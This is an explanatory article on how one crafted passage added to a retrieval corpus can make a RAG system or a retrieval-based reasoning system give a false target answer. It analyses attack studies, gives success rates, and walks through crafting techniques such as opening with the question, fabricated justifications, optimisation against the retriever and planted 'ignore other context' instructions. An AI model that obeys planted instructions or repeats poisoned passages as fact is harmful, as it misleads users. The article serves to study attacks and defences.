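# Single-document retrieval poisoning: how one crafted passage can take over a target question in retrieval-based LLM reasoning

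## How retrieved text reaches a language model

Single-document retrieval poisoning is an attack on question-answering systems that search a collection of texts before they answer. A search component fetches a handful of passages, and a large language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and adds one passage to the collection, aimed at one particular question, hoping that the search will retrieve it and the model will repeat its false answer.

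Researchers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without retrieval, a language model lacks information newer than its training data, has gaps in specialised fields, and sometimes states false information confidently. Retrieved text can fix some of these problems. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the attack, lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that use RAG.

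### One question, from corpus to answer

"Can you make and receive calls in airplane mode" is a harmless question that people have typed into Google. *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, includes it in a collection of real search queries paired with answers from Wikipedia. The answer is no. Wikipedia's article on airplane mode gives this answer in different words, stating that the setting stops a device's radio transmission and so disables telephony.

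A retrieval system searches a corpus, which is a collection of short passages. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each. They then ran every block through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers. The system computes these vectors in advance and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, a separate encoder turns it into a vector of the same size, and the system retrieves the passages whose vectors match it best. If somebody adds a passage later, the system encodes it in the same way and adds its vector to the same index, without any retraining.

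The component that scores passages against a query and returns the best ones is the retriever, and one that compares vectors is a dense retriever. Two formulas for the comparison are common. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, the dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors, which leaves only the angle between them:

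cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

In a simplified example with two-number vectors, suppose the airplane-mode question is (1, 2), the right paragraph is (2, 3), and a paragraph about airline meals is (3, 0). The right paragraph has a dot product of 8 with the question and a cosine of about 0.99, while the meals paragraph has 3 and about 0.45, so the right paragraph ranks first under either formula. The two formulas give identical scores when every vector has length 1; otherwise the dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths.

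Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders on pairs of questions and relevant passages, adjusting the encoders until a question's dot product with its own passage was higher than with other passages. No one assigned a meaning to the 768 numbers. The score is therefore a learned estimate of whether a passage is relevant to a question, and it does not measure whether the passage is true.

A lexical retriever instead scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. BM25, the standard one, gives rarer words more weight and ignores word order. On the airplane question, it would match "airplane" and "mode" in the right paragraph but not "calls", because Wikipedia uses "telephony" there. Karpukhin and colleagues give a clearer example, a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings whose answer is in a sentence about the "villain" Sauron. Dense retrieval can match different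 words with similar meanings. In their tests on Natural Questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with the dense retriever and 59.1% with BM25.

That advantage does not hold everywhere. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets, without training them on each dataset first, and found that dense retrievers often did worse than BM25. Rerankers were among the best performers. A reranker is a model that reads the query together with each passage a faster retriever has picked out, then reorders those passages. Because each score depends on the query, a reranker cannot compute its scores in advance, so it takes far more computing time per passage.

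Whatever the scoring method, the system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k. Poisoning experiments usually set k to 5. Software pastes those five passages and the question into one prompt, under an instruction to answer from the context, and the model writes its reply. In symbols, with Q for the question and C for the corpus:

answer = LLM(Q, Top-k(Q, C))

For the airplane question, the model should find the line about telephony among its five passages and answer "no". A simple prompt like this may omit each passage's author and date, so the model may have little besides the wording to evaluate the passages by.

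### One search or several

The system just described is plain RAG, which retrieves text once and then answers directly from it. Many newer systems add explicit reasoning between retrieval and the answer. The model first writes out intermediate steps in ordinary sentences, called a chain of thought. Because a language model produces each word based on all the text before it, these steps influence the answer.

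Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, study this second design, retrieval-based reasoning, with models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Their example is a question about the brother of the television cook Paula Deen. The model writes that it will go through the context step by step, notes the information about the brother in one passage and then in another, and combines this information to give his name, Earl W. "Bubba" Hiers. As in the first design, the search happens once, on the user's question, before the reasoning starts.

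Some questions need more than one search. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Answering it requires identifying the singer as Thom Yorke and then finding his date of birth, and the two facts may be in different passages. A model that can search repeatedly can look for the singer first, then write a new query with Yorke's name in it. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) describes the usual loop. The model reasons until it needs outside information, then writes a query. The retriever runs the query, the retrieved passages are added to the model's working, and the model resumes reasoning. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

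Papers often call such systems agentic RAG. According to *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, some earlier versions searched again after a set number of words of output, whether or not the model needed more information. Search agents often still rely on retrievers that developers optimised for stand-alone queries, as *ITER* (2026) points out.

The number of searches matters a good deal to an attacker. In plain RAG and in retrieval-based reasoning, the retriever receives the user's question, which the attacker can guess. In repeated search, the model writes the later queries, which depend on the earlier results.

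### What the attacker may do

Security researchers set out an attacker's goals, powers and knowledge in a threat model. Here the attacker picks a target question and a target answer, which is false. Zou and colleagues use the question of who runs OpenAI, with Tim Cook as the target answer. The attacker then writes a crafted passage c, adds it to the corpus, and succeeds if

LLM(Q, Top-k(Q, C ∪ {c})) = target answer

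The attacker can add one passage per target question, but cannot edit or delete any other passage or change the retriever, the model or the user's question. An experiment with 100 target questions therefore puts 100 crafted passages into a shared corpus. This limit is stricter than the one used by Zou and colleagues, who by default added five passages per question to a system that retrieved five, so the attacker's text could fill the entire context. In the same system, a single crafted passage leaves four places for other text.

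Retrieval poisoning differs from poisoning a model's training data, which changes the model's weights. It overlaps only partly with prompt injection, where the planted text contains instructions to the model. A crafted passage can consist entirely of false statements in plain prose, as in the attack that Lu, Li and colleagues built and tested in *ToxicRAG* (2026).

Who could add such a passage depends on where the corpus comes from. Wikipedia is open to editing, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. A corpus made from Wikipedia is a copy taken on a particular day (20 December 2018 for Karpukhin and colleagues), so it contains a false edit only if the edit was in place at the time of copying.

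For systems that search the web, publishing a page may be enough to get text to the model. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried this in February 2026 with an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, he says in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), also lists Google's Gemini. The test shows that getting text to a model can take little effort. It is weaker evidence about contested questions, because Germain had invented the contest and no honest page gave a different winner.

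Company files are a third route for retrieved text to reach a language model. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant that searches an organisation's documents. In its scenario, a saleswoman at a fictional company saves a false sales report to a shared drive, where both the assistant and her superiors can read it. She needs no special permissions. With only the false report planted, Copilot presented its account beside that of the genuine report, with links to both, and the researchers counted this as a failed attack.

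The attacker's knowledge also varies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker has little or none, though a black-box attacker may still be able to query the system. Poisoning papers use the terms more loosely and often apply them to one component at a time. In Zou and colleagues' work, a white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters but cannot inspect or query the language model. This is realistic because some products ship with a published retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. Their black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever.

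Song and colleagues also call their setting black-box, but their attacker can query the whole system and see its written reasoning, its final answer and the list of documents it retrieved. This is much more access than the other "black-box" setting allows, so success rates from the two should not be compared directly.

### The three test sets

Most experiments on the attack draw their questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA or MS MARCO. *MS MARCO* (2016) contains about a million questions from Bing's search logs, with passages from about 3.6 million web documents. Thakur and colleagues put all three datasets into a common format, and later papers quote the corpus sizes of these versions.

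| Test set | Source of questions | Source of passages | Passages in corpus | Average passages marked relevant per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 1.2 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers shown Wikipedia paragraphs | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 2.0 |
| MS MARCO | Bing searches | Web pages | 8,841,823 | 1.1 |

Answering HotpotQA's questions requires facts from more than one paragraph, so they are well suited to repeated search. The attack studies by Zou et al., Song et al. and Lu et al. all also use them with a single retrieval.

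The last column of the table helps show how difficult the attack is. If a question has one or two relevant passages and the system retrieves five, the rest will be passages that nobody has marked as relevant. Some of these may still be relevant, because annotators don't check millions of passages against every question. But a crafted passage in these tests may compete with only one or two genuine passages known to contain the information needed to answer the question.

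Lu and colleagues took 100 target questions from each dataset but did not search the full corpora in their main experiments. They indexed between 115 and 127 clean passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. A result on Natural Questions can therefore come from searching 2.7 million passages or little more than a hundred, and getting a passage into the top five is a very different task in the two cases.

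Studies typically test 100 questions per dataset, as Zou and colleagues and Song and colleagues do. Each question is worth one percentage point, so gaps of two or three points between attacks mean little. The systems also get some questions wrong without any attack. Before being attacked, the default system of Zou and colleagues answered 70% of its target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS MARCO.

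## What it means for one passage to dominate

A crafted passage can dominate a target question in three senses. It can enter the top-k, so that the model reads it. It can rank first, above every other passage. It can also determine the answer, meaning that the model gives the target answer with the passage in its context and would have answered differently without it. The attacker wants this third outcome. The passage must be in the top-k to achieve it, but ranking first is neither necessary nor sufficient.

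### One place out of five

A single passage fills one of the k retrieved places, so the attacker can't outnumber the other passages. But the attacker's passage may have to compete with only one or two of them, because the rest may not offer a rival answer.

Zou and colleagues measured how the attack's success depends on how many of the five passages were crafted. The percentages are the share of target questions that received the target answer.

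| Crafted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One crafted passage produced the target answer for about half the questions. A second added between 10 and 28 points.

In a small index, more than one crafted passage can reach the context for a question, even if only one was added per question. Lu and colleagues used a small index for Natural Questions, and crafted passages filled 45% to 47% of the top five results on average. A single passage could fill at most 20%, so the rest came from passages aimed at other questions.

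### Where the three senses come apart

A crafted passage can rank first without changing the model's answer. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 MS MARCO questions with one passage each, retrieving from the full corpus of 8.8 million passages. The crafted passage reached the top five for 99 questions, at an average rank of 1.08, yet the model gave the target answer to only 40. In a more extreme case, Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question itself, which filled all five places every time. Only 3% of answers on Natural Questions matched the target, because the copies contained no answer for the model to adopt.

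A passage that ranks higher can still have its answer adopted less often. Zhao and colleagues compared several versions of their passage on the same 100 Natural Questions items. The version that only asserted the false answer always reached the top five, with an average rank of 1.05, and the model adopted its answer 55.0% of the time. The full version, which acknowledged the true answer and then gave a fabricated reason for replacing it, ranked lower on average, at 1.42, but the model adopted its answer 84.5% of the time.

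The reverse case is a passage that ranks low and still changes the answer. In Lu and colleagues' main attack on Natural Questions, a crafted passage ranked first for 47 of the 100 questions, but each of the four models they tested gave the target answer to at least 86. So for at least 39 questions an honest passage ranked first and the model adopted the false answer anyway. (More than one crafted passage may have been in the context, for the reason given above.)

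The evidence on fifth place specifically is indirect, but a text's position in the prompt clearly matters. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested false notes on multiple-choice questions that the model otherwise never missed. A bare false note caused errors 21.7% of the time when it came last, just before the model answered, and 10.9% of the time in the system message at the start. With a false rationale attached, the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 67.2% when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came last. Zou and colleagues' prompt puts the retrieved passages before the question, so if software pastes them in rank order, the fifth passage sits closest to the question, which need not be a weak position.

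The position of the passage with the true answer also matters. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) includes a test that moved the only such passage among 20 retrieved passages. In the one model tested, this passage's position affected accuracy more than changing the number of passages from 10 to 30 did.

A passage can also decide the answer because it is the only one that addresses the question, like Thomas Germain's article about the hot dog contest he had invented. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) gave a model crafted passages with no other text. A single passage reproduced the false answer in 57 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA and 60 of 64 on Natural Questions. Adding a clean passage that answers the question can prevent this. In one of Zou and colleagues' failed attacks, the crafted text credited John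 Newton with the carol "What Child Is This?", but the context also included a clean passage naming William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

A passage decided the answer if the answer would have been different without it. Dahal and Xiong tested this by deleting the crafted passage, keeping the others in order and asking the question again. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 answers contained the target answer under attack, but 14 of those had also contained it before the attack. Of the other 46, 45 no longer contained it after the deletion.

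### Retrieval rate times adoption rate

Deciding the answer takes two steps, and Song and colleagues report a figure for each:

overall success rate = retrieval rate × adoption rate

The retrieval rate is the share of target questions for which the crafted passage reaches the top-k. The adoption rate is the share of those questions for which the model then gives the target answer. The simplest attack in their comparison states the false answer in one sentence. The retriever returned that sentence for 99 of 100 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct adopted its answer in 32.2% of those cases:

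0.99 × 0.322 ≈ 0.32

Their own passage, which they optimised using the target model's responses, gave these figures against Qwen3 on MS MARCO:

0.91 × 0.780 ≈ 0.71

The optimised passage's retrieval rate was eight points lower, but its adoption rate was almost 46 points higher. The two rows involve different models, but that explains little of the gap, since the optimised passage also reached 72% against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

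The product shows where an attack has room to improve. Perfect retrieval would raise the one-sentence attack's overall success by less than one point, so nearly all of its failures happen after the model has read the passage. A defender who kept half of the crafted passages out of the top five would halve overall success, if the model would have been as likely to adopt the blocked passages as the rest.

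The identity rests on an assumption. In full, with R for "the retriever returns the crafted passage" and T for "the model gives the target answer":

P(T) = P(R) × P(T | R) + P(not R) × P(T | not R)

The short version drops the last term. Zhao and colleagues drop it by definition, because they count a success only if the passage was in the top five. Elsewhere the term may not be zero. Dahal and Xiong, using a check that looks only for the target words, found the target answer in 17 of 100 HotpotQA responses with no crafted passage in the corpus.

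Word matching also overstates how often a model adopts the false answer, because a response can mention that answer in order to reject it. With one crafted passage per question, Dahal and Xiong counted 60 successes on HotpotQA by matching words. When a second language model judged whether each response endorsed the target answer, it counted 35 successes and rated nine others as unclear. Zou and colleagues found much smaller differences between word matching and human judgement when they used five crafted passages per question. One likely reason is that a model given only crafted text has no conflicting evidence to discuss.

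### Why adoption rates are hard to compare

Adoption rates exclude questions where retrieval failed. The adoption rates of two attacks with different retrieval rates therefore cover different sets of questions, and one set may be easier than the other.

In Song and colleagues' tests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a single passage in the style of Zou and colleagues had a retrieval rate of 99%, an adoption rate of 58.6% and an overall success rate of 58%. An unrefined version of Song and colleagues' own passage had rates of 74%, 71.6% and 53%. The unrefined passage looks 13 points more persuasive by adoption rate, but its overall success rate is five points lower.

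We can't tell from these totals which text is more persuasive. The unrefined passage missed the top five on 26 questions. If the rival passage succeeded on all 26, it succeeded on only 32 of the other 74; if it failed on all 26, it succeeded on 58 of them. On the questions where both passages reached the model, the rival passage's adoption rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 79%, so it could be well below or well above 71.6%.

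The sets may differ in difficulty because the corpus covers some questions less than others. If it contains hardly anything on a question, even a poorly matched passage can reach the top five, and no other retrieved passage will offer a competing answer. When the retrieval rate is low, the questions for which the passage is still retrieved may therefore be the ones where the model has the least evidence against it.

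Overall success avoids this problem because it counts all the questions, but the attacks must be tested on the same ones. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks this way, question by question. On Natural Questions, their attack succeeded on 22 questions where the strongest rival failed, and failed on five where the rival succeeded. On MS MARCO, it succeeded on 13 where the rival failed, and failed on 33 where the rival succeeded. Lu and colleagues ran their attacks separately and could not guarantee that each was tested on the same 100 questions, so the smaller gaps in their results may come from differences in the questions sampled.

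Researchers can compare persuasion alone by placing each passage in the context for every question, whether or not the retriever would have returned it. They can also compare only attacks whose passages are almost always retrieved. Zhao and colleagues' two versions qualify, with retrieval rates of 100% and 97%. The few questions where retrieval failed could not explain the gap between 55.0% and 84.5% adoption.

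### Flooding the context

PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, designs each crafted passage to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the passage's vector is close enough to the question's for the passage to rank in the top-k. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when the passage is its only context. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

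The two conditions can conflict. The bare question text met the first perfectly but failed the second. PoisonedRAG therefore joins text that matches the question to a payload that carries the false answer. Without the matching text, crafted passages filled only 48% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions, and overall success fell from 97% to 69%. On HotpotQA, the payloads ranked high enough on their own, and success was 100%.

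The default attack floods the context with five such passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 model, its success rates were 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The extra passages seem to work mainly by keeping clean text out of the context. Dahal and Xiong repeated the five-passage attack on HotpotQA and got 96 target answers. In every case, at least one of the five passages could produce the target answer as the model's only context, so the others weren't needed to make the claim believable. When Zou and colleagues raised k, the number of retrieved passages, to 50, about 90% of the context was clean and success on HotpotQA fell to 41%.

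Flooding remains common in newer work. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) uses five crafted passages per question, and *CamoDocs* (2026) uses ten, or 1,000 in a trial with 100 questions. The *CamoDocs* experiments suggest that too many crafted passages form a dense cluster of similar vectors, which a filter can find more easily. *InceptionRAG* (2026) splits the falsehood across two documents, and one pair per question was enough for success rates above 91% on Natural Questions. Readers can infer little about a single passage from any of these attacks' success rates without knowing how many passages were added per question.

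### Other attacks that poison text

Some attackers want a few passages to be retrieved for many questions. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes attacks that optimise passages for similarity to a broad range of queries, including ones the attacker has never seen, or to all queries about one concept. Frequent retrieval doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt a passage's answer. Zou and colleagues tested an earlier attack that used strings of random characters, which filled 99% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions but produced the target answer 1% of the time.

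A passage written for one question is usually not retrieved for others. Zhao and colleagues added 100 crafted passages to the corpus and asked 100 unrelated questions, and none of the passages ranked in the top five results for any of them. Zou and colleagues found that, in their black-box setting, crafted passages affected retrieval for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions. In one such case, a false passage about the number of Death Stars in Star Wars was retrieved for a question about the seasons of *The Clone Wars*.

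Prompt injection can also enter through the corpus, but it plants an instruction and depends on the model obeying text it should only read, not on the model accepting a false statement as evidence. In Song and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a planted instruction to give the target answer succeeded on 34% of questions, close to the 32% for the one-sentence falsehood. Adding an order to ignore the other context raised the instruction's success rate to 65%. The instruction still has to be retrieved, so its overall success rate is the same product of two rates.

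Poisoned training data makes the falsehood part of the model, so it needs no retrieval, and its effects are harder to contain. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), training on false facts lowered the accuracy of all eight models by 3.3 to 26.4 points in a game that depended on those facts. Gemma-2-9B lost the most accuracy but chose the planted answer only 10.3 points more often, so many of its new errors were other wrong answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that kept asserting a planted falsehood even after further training on poisoned data had made their writing repetitive and incoherent. An operator who finds a crafted passage in a corpus can delete it, and Dahal and Xiong's removal test suggests that this will usually remove the false answer too.

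## Why a passage written for one question outranks honest passages

On the standard test sets, crafted passages usually reach the top-k, even in corpora of millions, as Zhao and colleagues' attack showed.

A retriever scores a passage only by how well it matches the query, so being false doesn't lower a passage's score. The attacker also knows the target question and can write for it, whereas honest authors wrote for other purposes. Finally, the crafted passage only has to outrank the fifth-best honest passage, so the millions ranked below that one don't affect the outcome. Experiments support all three explanations, but rewording the question can push the crafted passage out of the top results, and so can a handful of honest pages written for the same question.

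### Only the match counts

The dot product and the cosine both use only the question's vector and the passage's. The score S(Q, T) of a passage T for a question Q therefore has no term for truth, author or date. It has no term for the other passages either, so a passage that contradicts the rest of the corpus scores the same as it would if every other passage agreed with it. Adding a crafted passage c leaves the honest scores unchanged, and c enters the top-k whenever

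S(Q, c) > the k-th highest honest score

BM25 is an exception, because new passages can slightly change a word's weight by making the word rarer or more common. The score still doesn't depend on what the other passages claim.

If ranking depends only on how well a passage matches the query, a passage with no information should be able to rank high. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested this with 623 queries from two small BEIR collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical ones). For each query they added five documents containing only the query's text. With BGE-small, a publicly available dense retriever, at least one of the five reached the top ten for every query. The researchers then appended instructions unrelated to the query, such as a translation task. At least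 one of the five still reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact queries and 98.8% of NFCorpus queries.

Attacking with five documents per query is easier than with one, but Sung and colleagues also tested a single document per query. They used a hybrid retriever that merges rankings from BM25 and a simple vector method. The crafted document reached the top ten for all SciFact queries and 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. It displaced little honest evidence on SciFact, where the top ten still contained a relevant document for 64.7% of queries, compared with 66.3% before the attack.

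### Writing for a known question

The Wikipedia article on airplane mode was written to explain a phone setting, so its author had no reason to use the words of someone asking about calls, but an attacker can copy those words exactly. Zou and colleagues' black-box attack starts the crafted passage with the whole question, because they reasoned that no other text would be more similar to it. On MS MARCO, their payloads filled 36% of the top five retrieval places on their own and 89% with the question in front.

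A crafted passage can rank highly without copying the question. AuthChain, an attack described in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), adds one passage per question that covers the people, things and relationships in the question without repeating it. These passages reached the top five for 98% of questions in HotpotQA, 91% in MS MARCO and 94% in Natural Questions. Single passages that opened with the question did only slightly better, at 100%, 93% and 97%. A version of AuthChain that mainly attributed the false answer to an authority, and focused less on the rest of the question, reached 68% on MS MARCO and 65% on Natural Questions.

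The attacker may not need to know the question's full wording. Sung and colleagues took 162 SciFact queries with at least eight words, not counting very short and very common ones, and used only some of those words in the crafted documents. Two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the total, put a crafted document in the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. Four words raised this to 89.5%. Each query had five crafted documents in a corpus of about 5,000, so a single passage in a larger corpus would probably need more of the wording.

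### A toy calculation

A crafted passage also has to contain its false answer, which leaves less room for text that matches the question. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much of the passage the false answer can take up before the passage loses its place in the ranking.

Suppose a passage's vector p mixes two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. One is the question's direction q, with weight a. The other is an unrelated payload direction u, with weight b:

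p = a·q + b·u

Because q and u are perpendicular, the dot product of p and q is a, and the length of p is √(a² + b²). So

cos(q, p) = a / √(a² + b²)

With equal weights, the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the fifth-best honest passage scores 0.80, the crafted passage misses the top five. In general, to beat an honest score of s it needs

a/b > s / √(1 − s²)

For s = 0.80, this gives 0.80/0.60, or 4/3, so the question part must weigh at least a third more than the payload. A passage with a = 2 and b = 1 has a cosine of about 0.89, well above the 0.80 needed for retrieval.

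| Fifth-best honest score | Smallest a/b that beats it |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.90 | 2.06 |
| 0.95 | 3.04 |

The payload can outweigh the part of the passage that matches the question if the competing honest passages are weak matches, but the question part must weigh three times as much as the payload if they are very strong ones. The formula does not include the number of passages in the corpus, so a larger corpus matters only if it contains better honest matches, which raise s.

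### How real encoders differ

A real encoder processes the whole passage at once instead of adding two ready-made directions. Each word can change how the encoder represents the others, so you can't work out a and b by counting words.

The payload is also rarely unrelated to the question, since it is a false answer to that question. If r is the cosine between the question and payload directions, the formula becomes

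cos(q, p) = (a + b·r) / √(a² + b² + 2abr)

With equal weights, r = 0.28 is enough to raise the cosine to 0.80. An on-topic payload therefore lowers the passage's cosine less than in the simple version.

When a retriever uses separate encoders for questions and passages, as Karpukhin and colleagues' does, even a passage that copies the question exactly may have a cosine similarity below 1 with the question.

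A passage's rank also depends on whether the operator encodes passages with their titles when building the index. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) compares the vectors of the same passages with and without titles and finds a cosine of only 0.43 to 0.68 on longer passages. Adding a title moved those vectors further than an equal-weight payload moves the toy passage away from the question. An attacker who doesn't know how the operator handles titles therefore can't predict exactly where a passage will rank.

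The data do fit one prediction of the toy example, that a payload lowers a passage's score more when the question part is short. SciFact queries contain 8.33 usable words on average and NFCorpus queries 2.48. When Sung and colleagues appended the unrelated instructions in their BGE-small test, ranking quality hardly changed on SciFact (0.269 to 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1). On NFCorpus it recovered from 0.137 to 0.205, so the longer crafted documents did less damage to the honest ranking there. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two collections differ in other ways.

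### Adding a false sentence to a top-ranked passage

An attacker could start from an honest passage that already ranks first and add a sentence giving the false answer. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested this on 3,452 Natural Questions items and found that the passage usually no longer ranked first after the sentence was added.

SilentRetrieval is a two-stage attack that needs white-box access to the retriever, here a dense retriever called Contriever. It starts with a copy of the honest passage that ranks first for the target question. In the first stage, an optimiser replaces words in the copy, several at a time, to bring its vector close to the question's. It rejects versions with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, so that the result still reads like ordinary prose. In the second stage, a language model writes a sentence that states the target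 answer in the passage's style, and the attack appends it. Qian added one finished passage per question to a corpus of 361,000 passages, then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Passage added to the corpus | Reached the top ten | Questions given the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked passage plus false sentence, without optimisation | 38.2% | 14.7% |
| Optimised passage, without a false sentence | 84.6% | 21.3% |
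| Optimised passage plus false sentence | 84.6% | 57.5% |

Without optimisation, the copy missed the top ten for 62% of questions, although it was the best match in the corpus before the new sentence was added and that sentence was on topic. Qian attributes this to the retriever encoding the passage as a whole, so a sentence can fit the surrounding text and still move the passage's vector away from the question's.

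When the top scores are close together, a modest addition to a passage's vector could lower its rank by many places. Suppose the top-ranked passage has a cosine of 0.85 with the question and the tenth-ranked passage has 0.80. Now add to the top passage's vector a component that is perpendicular to both that vector and the question's, and b times as long as the passage's vector. The cosine drops to 0.85/√(1 + b²), which is below 0.80 once b exceeds about 0.36.

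The optimised passage reached the top ten for only 84.6% of questions, with or without the false sentence, although the passage it came from ranked first for all of them. Qian says the first stage may lower the original rank somewhat to make the passage withstand the added sentence. It is not clear why a procedure that maximises similarity would lower the rank at all.

The last column of the table needs more caution. The model gave the target answer to 21.3% of questions when the added passage contained no false sentence, but to only 14.7% when it was the unoptimised copy, which did contain one. Qian calls these answers incidental, and some of the full attack's 57.5% may be incidental too. The retrieval rate relevant to the answer is also 76.8%, not 84.6%, because the language model read only the top five passages in this test, and the crafted passage was among them for 76.8% of questions.

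Further tests support the idea that a crafted passage ranks highly because it is written for one question. In a separate run, the method got its passage into the top ten for 85.2% of questions when it began from its usual starting passage. Starting from a random passage on the same topic lowered this rate by 6.3 points, and starting from a random passage from anywhere in the corpus lowered it by 22.1 points, to about 63%. That is still far higher than the rate for the best honest match with an unoptimised false sentence. When Qian optimised one passage for two related questions, the rate was 76.3%, and for five questions it was 58.4%. Honest passages usually have to serve many possible questions, and nobody has optimised them for any.

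Keeping the prose natural also makes the passage less likely to rank in the top ten. Tightening the perplexity limit lowered the top-ten rate by 8.3 points, while loosening it raised the rate by 3.3.

Qian's absolute figures may understate how easily a single passage is retrieved. In this test, Qian's version of the PoisonedRAG attack reached the top ten for 78.6% of questions. In *One Shot Dominance*, single PoisonedRAG passages reached the top five for 97% of questions, with the same retriever and a corpus seven times larger. The studies used different questions and versions of the attack, which may explain the gap. SilentRetrieval's passages also did worse on retrievers they were not optimised for.

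### More passages or better ones

A larger corpus should hinder a crafted passage only by supplying better honest matches, and the top honest scores rise slowly as the corpus grows. If honest scores followed a bell curve, for example, the fifth-best would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average in a corpus of 100,000 passages and about 5.0 in a corpus of 21 million. The second corpus is 210 times larger, but the score to beat is only about 1.1 standard deviations higher.

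Qian ran SilentRetrieval in corpora across this range.

| Passages in corpus | Reached the top ten | Questions given the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The top-ten rate fell by 12.2 points and overall success by 18.3. Qian suggests that success fell further because the honest passages in larger corpora also weaken the crafted passages that still reach the top ten.

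Because of the sampling, these figures mainly measure the effect of corpus size. They are weak evidence of what happens when a corpus gains many more good pages on the target question. Every corpus of 361,000 passages or more contains the full 361,000-passage set, about 109,000 of which came from a collection of relevant passages and close distractors. Qian enlarged this set with samples of other Wikipedia passages and kept the ratio of questions to relevant passages roughly constant.

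For the three largest corpora, Qian tested only 1,500 of the 3,452 questions, so those results have a margin of error of about 2 to 2.5 points. The overall decline is much larger than that, but the shape of the curve between 5 million and 21 million passages is uncertain. The share of crafted passages also fell, from 3.45% of the smallest corpus to 0.016% of the largest, because each corpus included all 3,452 of them. Sung and colleagues found that crafted documents aimed at other queries can take places in the top ten, which would mostly affect the small corpora.

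When Zou and colleagues added five crafted passages per question, corpus size had almost no effect on how many were retrieved. On Natural Questions, the crafted passages filled 96% of the top five places in a corpus of 2.7 million passages and 95% in one of 21 million. On MS MARCO questions, their share even rose, from 89% to 95%, when the system searched 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of 8.8 million web passages, probably because Wikipedia had fewer close matches for questions that people had typed into Bing.

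Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did the reverse and strengthened the competing passages while barely changing the size of the corpus. They found that in the original Natural Questions corpus, the top five retrieved passages for most questions included only one that supported the correct answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write more such passages for each target question and put the question at the start of each one. Then they ran the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, again with five crafted passages per question.

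| Honest passages added per question | Growth of the corpus | Crafted share of the top five | Questions given the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 96% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 48% | 11% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 19% | 3% |

Five good honest passages per question did far more to keep crafted text out than millions of ordinary ones.

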